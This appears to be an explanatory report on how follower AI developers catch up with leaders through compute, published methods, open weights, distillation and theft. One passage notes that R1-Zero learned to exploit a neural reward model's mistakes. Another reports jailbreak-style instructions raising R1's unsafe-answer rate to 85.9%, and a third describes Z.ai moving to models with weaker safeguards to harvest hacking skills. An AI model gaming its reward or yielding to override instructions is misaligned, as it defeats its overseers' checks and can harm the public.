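The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026) describes two developers that start with $1,000 each. One multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, and the other never increases its spending. The table assumes that better methods and chips together make everyone's money go 3.9 times further each year (3 × 1.3). It shows the avoidable loss as a percentage of its starting value, and how long ago the growing developer was at the other's current level.

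| Year | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Gap in points | Fixed budget is behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1% | 66.6% | 14.5 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 53.3% | 29.5% | 23.8 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 35.1% | 13.1% | 22.0 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 12.3% | 1.7% | 10.6 | 4.8 years |

The gap in loss between the two developers widens for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though by the tenth year the large developer is spending over 300,000 times as much as the small one. Yet the small developer's lag in years keeps growing.

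Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson took up this problem with Fogelson, Brown and other colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). They prove that the gap eventually closes on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a score without a limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Both the length of the tasks a model can complete and its score on Ho and colleagues' capability scale grow faster than that. On the latter, which rises with the logarithm of compute, the leader's advantage over a developer with a fixed budget grows by the same number of points every year, indefinitely.

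A model can look nearly as good as its rival or much worse, depending on the job. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants the work done between checks to be correct. Once models get it right almost every time, she has little reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest job the model can finish, so he benefits from every improvement. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. On a test of single steps, their scores differ by less than a percentage point. On a 100-step job that fails if any step is wrong, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%, assuming mistakes are independent.

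The dispute is more about which measure matters than about the mathematics. Cheap models will probably catch up on tasks with a natural end point, such as transcribing speech. In contests, such as stock trading and court cases, which Pilz and colleagues give as examples, the leader's advantage may last because even a small edge can decide who wins. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy notes that the convergence argument may fail if models learn from synthetic data instead of imitating people. It reports rapid convergence among commercial models with fixed running budgets but calls the data sparse. In the example with $1,000, the gap first widens for three years, which is longer than most of the lags governments worry about today.

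### Advances that need a lot of compute

The waiting formula uses the same g for everyone. That would be wrong if the best new methods helped only developers with a lot of compute.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide methods accordingly. Compute-independent advances help about equally at any scale, while compute-dependent ones do little or even harm in small models and pay off in large ones. To compare them, they calculate a compute-equivalent gain:

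gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

Based on published results, the estimated gain is 20 to 50 for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Both are classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances have smaller gains, about 1.7 each for layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode each word's position.

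They then tested five methods on small language models, one with about 50 million weights and one with about 110 million.

| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
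| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The independent methods helped at both sizes, although FlashAttention mostly saved time rather than operations. This supports the view that a developer short of compute can still make progress. The evidence on compute-dependent methods is weaker, because they did worse than the baseline in the smaller model and about as well in the larger one, so the experiment never reached a scale at which they produced a clear gain. Sanderson and colleagues also did not test the two methods with the largest estimated gains, since they did not compare the transformer with older designs or try mixture-of-experts. The gains from the supposedly independent methods shrank as the model grew. Both dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should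 give a gain of at least 1, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, summarised by Epoch AI, Hans Gundlach of the Meek Models paper and his colleagues compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain would exceed 20,000-fold, mostly from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

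If this is right, a university with little compute saves much less than the waiting formula predicts. Large Chinese developers, by contrast, have enough compute to benefit from methods that need scale. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on better chips for similar or worse performance. They add that some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

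The pattern might also reflect what researchers have been looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were expanding their compute at the time. Developers who cannot expand their compute have more reason to look for methods that work with less of it.

### Data, running costs and skill

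Pilz and colleagues assume that developers have enough training data. Ho now thinks that most of the progress that Epoch AI estimated may come from better data, including text generated by other models and tasks built for training. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A follower with enough chips but poorer data would need more compute than the formula predicts, or would also have to pay for better data.

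The formula also leaves out the cost of running a model after training. The smaller Qwen model in Scher's comparison cost about as much per token as the larger one, but it generated so many more tokens that its answers cost more. Scher thinks this matters little for misuse, and cites a study in which language models produced working attacks on software for about $24 each. One commenter replied that running costs matter for the hardest tasks a model can do. They matter even more to a government that wants to use a model across a whole country, because that takes many chips however cheap the training was.

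Pilz and colleagues point out that money for compute doesn't guarantee a good model without able engineers. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate methods that all developers share from those that belong to one developer. Over the period it covers, shared progress made training 7.5 times more efficient, while differences between developers' own methods changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. The paper concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. With the same budget as the most efficient developer, the least efficient would be 2.3 years behind if its effective compute grew sixfold each year, or 3.7 years behind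 if it grew threefold, unless it could learn the better methods from someone else.

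## Published research, released models and researchers who move

A developer with poor methods can lawfully learn better ones by reading what others publish, downloading the models they release, or hiring people who have worked for them. A paper explains the idea behind an advance. Released weights provide a working system, usually without the data and code that produced it. New hires bring skills that nobody has written down, such as recognising early that a training run is going wrong and knowing what to change.

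The experiments by Sanderson and colleagues suggested that some published ideas do little for a reader who lacks compute. Josephson (2025), who worked on those experiments, writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that multi-query attention, a memory-saving method from 2019, showed little benefit until models grew. Google's PaLM and the Emirati model Falcon later used it. Josephson concludes that developers with the most compute also have an advantage in research. Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outsiders have.

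### How Meta copied GPT-3

The best-documented older case is GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, reconstructs how other developers matched it and describes the field as of November 2022, just before ChatGPT. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind, Google's British laboratory, had a better model seven months later but held back its paper for about nine months. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and released its version, OPT-175B, in May 2022, a gap Cottier counts as 23 months.

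| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer chips account for much of the saving, and Meta could also use software and research that others had published since 2020. Cottier found that a shortage of compute held most developers back, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the ideas were public.

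Money and skill could partly replace each other. With about $10 million for compute, a developer could afford some failed runs and needed only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models. A developer with $2 million had to get nearly everything right, and Cottier thought only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to do that. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

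Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but in Cottier's view they did not know how useful it would be. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up copying. Even so, he estimates that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and the research behind it secret, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

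### How DeepSeek matched o1

OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which it launched on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's announcement, reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks, and includes charts of accuracy rising with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It leaves out the algorithm, the training data and the size of the model. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead. Its reasons were competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable.

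DeepSeek released R1 and its weights four months later and described how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) compares R1 with the full version of o1 from December 2024. It uses OpenAI's reported scores for o1 because that model was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
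| GPQA Diamond, science | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot, editing code | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 had caught up in mathematics but was behind in factual knowledge. In science, it scored slightly below even o1-preview. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were released after R1 was trained, it solved 75% and o1 solved 80%.

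DeepSeek began with an experimental version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared the final results with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave each answer a reward, which for mathematics was 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training software then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

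advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. (This example omits a smaller detail, a reward for laying out the answer properly.) If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that can already sometimes solve some of the problems. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

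DeepSeek's own researchers had proposed this algorithm in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to the usual one. They still had to find out much of what OpenAI had kept to itself:

- Models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights did not improve on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Training worked on models with 32 billion weights or more.
- Rewarding each step of the reasoning failed, partly because it was hard to say what counts as a step or whether a step was correct.
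- Searching through possible continuations, as Google's AlphaGo did with moves in the game of Go, failed because text offers far more possibilities than a board game.
- When another neural network did the scoring, the model learned to exploit its mistakes, so DeepSeek used fixed rules for problems with checkable answers.

R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. Training on a few thousand readable examples helped, but the intermediate model scored only 59% on AIME. Further rounds of training raised this to 79.8% in the final R1. Anyone who reads the paper can avoid repeating these failures, which otherwise only DeepSeek's staff would have known about.

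The reasoning stage took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes earlier experiments on smaller models and the training of DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 started from. V3's 2.8 million chip-hours would have cost $5.6 million at the same price, so turning it into a reasoning model added only about 5% to the compute. DeepSeek therefore already had most of what it needed, whereas Meta had to pay for a whole new model. This helps to explain why DeepSeek needed four months to match a method OpenAI had hidden, while Meta needed 23 to copy one OpenAI had published.

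R1 may have drawn on OpenAI's models as well as its announcement. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but say this was not deliberate. Those pages could hardly have contained o1's reasoning, because V3's knowledge ended in July 2024, before o1's release. They also applied reinforcement learning to an Alibaba mathematics model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's finished version, so the method works without any reasoning text from o1.

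DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. It also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, two based on Meta's Llama and four on Alibaba's Qwen. But DeepSeek did not provide everything needed to repeat the training, and the paper has only a placeholder where the address of the training data should be. Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts open-weight models, started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct the process. By March 2025 the project had already produced a new model for competitive programming, according to Tech Brew (2025).

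### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Few of the people who built DeepSeek's models had learned their skills in the United States. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five major papers. According to The Decoder, more than half had never left China to study or work. The Hoover Institution, the American think tank that published the study, gives figures for the 201 whose earlier careers the pair could identify with confidence. Of these, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 had American employers. Only 49, or 24%, had held a research position in the United States.

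Zegart and Johnston found that 63% of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States and that nearly 70% now worked in China. Their later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Time spent in the United States did not predict who would stay there. Most of the 13 who had been there for five years or more also went back, although 13 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

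The researchers with American experience may matter out of proportion to their number. In the update, the 80 who had ever had an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. The median for all contributors was 681, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a few very highly cited authors can pull up an average.

Citations and past employers are also only a rough guide to what someone can do. Someone can spend a year at an American university without learning to train a frontier model, and publication records miss engineers who don't write papers. Still, the study shows that China can assemble a team of mostly Chinese-trained researchers capable of matching o1. The Hoover Institution warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students could backfire by encouraging China to train more of its own researchers and by reducing American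 influence. Based on the 2025 figures, such restrictions would not have directly affected the careers of about three quarters of DeepSeek's researchers.

### Who publishes and who releases in 2026

In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. They did, and by 2026 outsiders often could not even tell how much compute a leading American model had used. Epoch AI lists a speculative estimate for GPT-5 and none for OpenAI's flagship models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, but it has estimates for several Chinese open-weight models from the same period, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Meta released the weights of OPT-175B and Llama but offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 flagship, only through an API.

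American companies still release some weights, but the strongest open-weight models now come from China. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. An open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba released eleven days earlier scores 145.8, although the margins of error overlap. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was about 11 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, which was still OpenAI's strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's table.

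*The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that R1's success encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their weights, and explains this as a strategy for getting models used and built into products as widely as possible. Companies can reverse this commercial choice. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

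Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) treats openness as a matter of degree. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights but attach conditions to their use. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2 Thinking and Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in this way, while many other Chinese models have no such limits.

Developers around the world fine-tune these models, which means training them further for a particular language or task. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face started from a Chinese one, according to The Decoder. Most of the new models that attracted attention on the site that year were Chinese or based on Chinese models. These figures include developers in China, and they count uploads rather than users, so a hobbyist who uploads 20 versions counts for more than a bank that runs one private copy.

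### Why a release cannot be recalled

OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview from its API, and software that depended on it has had to switch to another model. DeepSeek could not withdraw R1 in the same way, because other people have copies. If DeepSeek discovers a dangerous flaw in R1, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

Some safeguards are also missing when people run a released model outside its developer's service. DeepSeek's own service uses a separate risk-control system to screen conversations. Guo and colleagues tested R1 with and without this system, first on plain questions about harmful subjects and then on similar questions with added instructions meant to override the model's training.

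| Share of unsafe answers | Plain questions | With instructions to defeat safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's risk-control system | 8.5% | 4.3% |

People who download R1's weights get only the model, without separate safety controls. Guo and colleagues advise anyone who builds a service on an open-weight model to add such controls, but someone who wants harmful answers will ignore that advice.

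### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Users of o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning, while researchers can read R1's full reasoning and examine or alter its weights without asking permission.

Open release also makes models cheaper to use. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that someone with a copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model similar to GPT-3, could generate 150 million words for about $240 of computing. The same amount of text from GPT-3 cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. A poorer country could adapt such a model to its own languages, though it would need people able to run it.

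Many governments and companies also want to avoid depending on a single supplier. A foreign service can be hard to access, as o1 was for DeepSeek, and even paying customers can lose a model when it is retired, as o1-preview was. A country that has a good model's weights can keep using the model as long as it has chips to run it.

Opponents answer that the same release reaches criminals and hostile governments, and that nobody can reverse it. Cottier also thinks sharing research helps the leading developers reach more powerful AI sooner and increases the number competing to build it, so he regards less publication as good overall. He proposes that companies privately discuss the risks of revealing important methods, and that they give outsiders controlled access to large datasets instead of publishing them.

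The effect of secrecy depends on whom it is meant to stop. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but a capable company with a strong base model still matched it in four months. Access to weights matters far more to people who could never train such a model. In 2022, Cottier was 85% confident that only well-funded AI companies and their partners had built anything like GPT-3, yet he thought hundreds or thousands of people could run such a model independently. Keeping weights private can deny those people a capability until another developer releases a model that is as good.

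The harm or benefit of releasing a model depends on what is already available. If an American company published a model weaker than the best Kimi model, it would give criminals little they could not already download, but it would give foreign users an alternative to Chinese models. The first open release of a new and dangerous capability is more serious, because a single company in one country can make that capability available everywhere.

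## Training on a rival's outputs, and stealing its models

Even when a model's weights and methods are secret, a developer can collect its answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, became a subject of dispute between governments in 2026, when American companies and security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it on an enormous scale. Stealing the weights would give a rival much more than distillation does. The best-known prosecution for AI theft concerned the design of Google's computers rather than a model.

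### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects several thousand faulty programs, sends each one to a stronger model through an API, and asks for a repair with an explanation. It then runs the repaired programs, throws away the ones that still fail, and keeps the rest as training data. The weaker model (the student) learns to predict the answers of the stronger one (the teacher) word by word, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages.

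A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts at a task against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce the kinds of responses that scored well. Some developers also use the teacher to write new tasks for the student.

"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the American researcher Nathan Lambert, traces it to a 2015 paper in which a student model learns all the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to possible next words. A teacher might give "repair" 60%, "fix" 30% and "replace" 10%. Someone with the teacher's weights can read all three numbers at once, while an API customer usually sees only the chosen word and needs many answers to estimate the probabilities.

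How much a student model learns depends on its size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
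| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores about 10 points lower than the largest on MATH but 44 points lower on the AIME, which has harder problems. Factual knowledge also transfers poorly. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that involve recalling many facts. More data doesn't always help. Lambert reports many cases in which training on a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse.

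### What Anthropic and the US government report

The most detailed public counts come from Anthropic, which is not a neutral source. It competes with the companies it accuses, doesn't sell access to Claude in China, forbids customers from training competing models on Claude without permission, and supports export controls on chips. Outsiders also can't check its logs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave figures for five companies that total about 190 million. These counts cover such different periods that a daily average, calculated here from the September figures, gives a fairer comparison.

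| Company | February report | September report | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |

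MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges in the February report and DeepSeek for less than 1%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, a follower can start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, and most of the lag comes from later steps such as sorting the data, training and testing.

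The totals also depend on how much of the traffic Anthropic identifies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba for April to June in an earlier letter to two US senators. The September figure is five times as large, although the two periods overlap. Alibaba's traffic peaked at just under 3 million exchanges a day, so July alone could hardly explain the difference, and Anthropic probably missed some of the earlier traffic when it wrote the letter.

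Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training. As a result, sensitive information reached an American company. One user, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese army, submitted surveillance data about a single person. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

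On 8 September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also claimed that DeepSeek had used organised campaigns to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek maintains that V3 picked up OpenAI's answers only by accident.

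### What Chinese documents and officials say

Chinese researchers have written openly about training on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

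Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models. But in January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy that supports distillation in general as a way to get cheaper AI into factories.

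These documents show that the practice is common, but the published projects are mostly small, so they don't establish that the companies' best models depend on it. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable capability to copy because it is the most expensive to build.

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American agencies a day later. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and said the accusations had no basis in evidence or law, as National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports. Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side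 was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

The ministry is right that distillation happens in both directions. The American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at the start of one stage of training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI. The main legal difference is permission. Thinking Machines had a lawful way to use Kimi's output, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese companies broke its terms and used fraudulent accounts. But breaking a supplier's terms is not automatically theft, and Reuters notes that distillation itself is not illegal.

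Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can improve a model's design and also train it on Claude's answers.

### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

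Epoch AI's estimate lies between these positions. Epoch guesses that distillation could make compute several times more effective, but probably not ten times, for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute, which is roughly the position of many Chinese companies. The evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

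The waiting formula for smaller budgets shows what such a saving could mean. At the sixfold yearly saving that Ho and colleagues estimated for models not known to be distilled, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute waits about 15 months to match today's best model. If distillation cuts the requirement by a further factor of three, the wait falls to eight months:

ln(10 / 3) / ln(6) ≈ 0.67 years

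The factor of three only illustrates "several". At that factor, distillation could account for a large part of the catching up, though the follower would still need its own compute.

Lambert instead estimated the amount of data. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax together 150 to 400 billion tokens in the February figures. He thinks that much data could noticeably improve the later stages of training, since Olmo 3, which he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities, and he called DeepSeek's share negligible. That share may still matter for a narrow skill, because 150,000 exchanges could contain nearly 4 billion tokens, about as many as Epoch AI says it takes to distil R1. Lambert's assessment also predates the much larger September figures.

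*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) plays down the effect further. It comes from a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models. The paper argues that training on another model's answers mainly gives a model a good starting point, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, because this training has to strengthen things the model itself does. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this point, since it learned to reason without any examples of reasoning.

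The post also suggests that Chinese companies could get training data from Chinese experts instead of American models. American developers already pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to have specialists solve problems and write down how they did it. Chinese developers could do the same, but it would be slower and more expensive. On this view, losing access to American models would slow their progress but not stop it.

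A company that learns from the leaders should also need fewer experiments of its own, leaving more of its research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI tested this with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before going public. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and with only three companies in the comparison, Epoch AI calls the result inconclusive.

A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if its developer adds enough training of its own. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was for a time better than the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", as quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). His conclusion doesn't follow,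 though Lambert still considers it unlikely that Chinese models will overtake American ones through distillation.

### What happened when safeguards improved

If Chinese developers depend on the outputs of American models, better safeguards should slow them down. Anthropic now blocks requests it recognises as distillation, shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and can require proof of identity. It says Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Z.ai then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, where its staff thought the safeguards were weaker. Soon afterwards it released GLM-5.3, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that model's hacking ability came from the campaign.

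Safeguards also have a cost for honest customers, because a clear and complete explanation is useful to a paying user and to a student model for the same reason. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe this trade-off mathematically. The teacher may change its answers only within a limit that keeps them useful, and its best defence then has this form:

new chance of an answer ∝ original chance × e^(−λ × value of the answer to a student)

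The more change the teacher allows to its answers, the larger λ can be, and a larger λ makes the answers most valuable to a student less likely. Suppose two answers are equally likely and one is worth one unit more to a student. With λ = 1, the chance of giving the more valuable answer falls from 50% to 27%. In tests on mathematics problems, defences worked much less well against students that adapted to them, which scored roughly 50% higher than students that trained on every answer equally. Students learned something even from summaries of commercial models' reasoning. Allouah and colleagues conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

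Toner (2026) described a similar trade-off in testimony to the US Senate. She said AI companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse in general, partly because stricter checks make their products harder to use.

In late November 2026, there were signs that safeguards against distillation were working. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better protection against distillation. Another said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get. These details come from a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

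This is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The sources are anonymous, they don't say how many weeks or months of delay the safeguards caused, and employees may prefer to blame an outside obstacle for a late product. A new American rule on overseas data centres also took effect on 19 November, so it is hard to tell what caused any later delays. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says that anti-distillation measures will affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on compute will mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagships.

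Still, the reports are consistent with Chinese developers depending on distillation to a limited extent. Better safeguards reportedly caused delays, which should not have happened if distillation hardly mattered. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, that same month, which would have been difficult if Chinese developers could do little without distillation. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta also suggests that one company's safeguards achieve little while another company offers a comparable model with weaker safeguards. This dependence lends some support to ChinaTalk's argument that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too.

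### Stolen weights and trade secrets

Distillation requires access to the teacher model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A rival that wanted such a model would have to steal its weights.

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model, including the factual knowledge and difficult skills that a model trained on its outputs tends to lack. Even a model with 3 trillion weights, the size planned for GLM-5.5, fits on an ordinary hard drive, since it takes up 3 terabytes at one byte per weight.

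But the thief would still need many chips to use the model widely, and the weights alone would not be enough to build its successor. The stolen copy would fall behind as the original developer built better models.

A company can't use stolen trade secrets to answer questions, as it could a stolen model, but they may help it build several generations of models. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files containing such secrets to a personal account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

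While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. One of its documents said it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The plan shows that such a thief hopes to skip years of engineering, but it understates what would still be missing. Even with a description of Google's chips, the company would need a factory that could make them, and software for ten thousand chips is of little use to a company that can't get that many.

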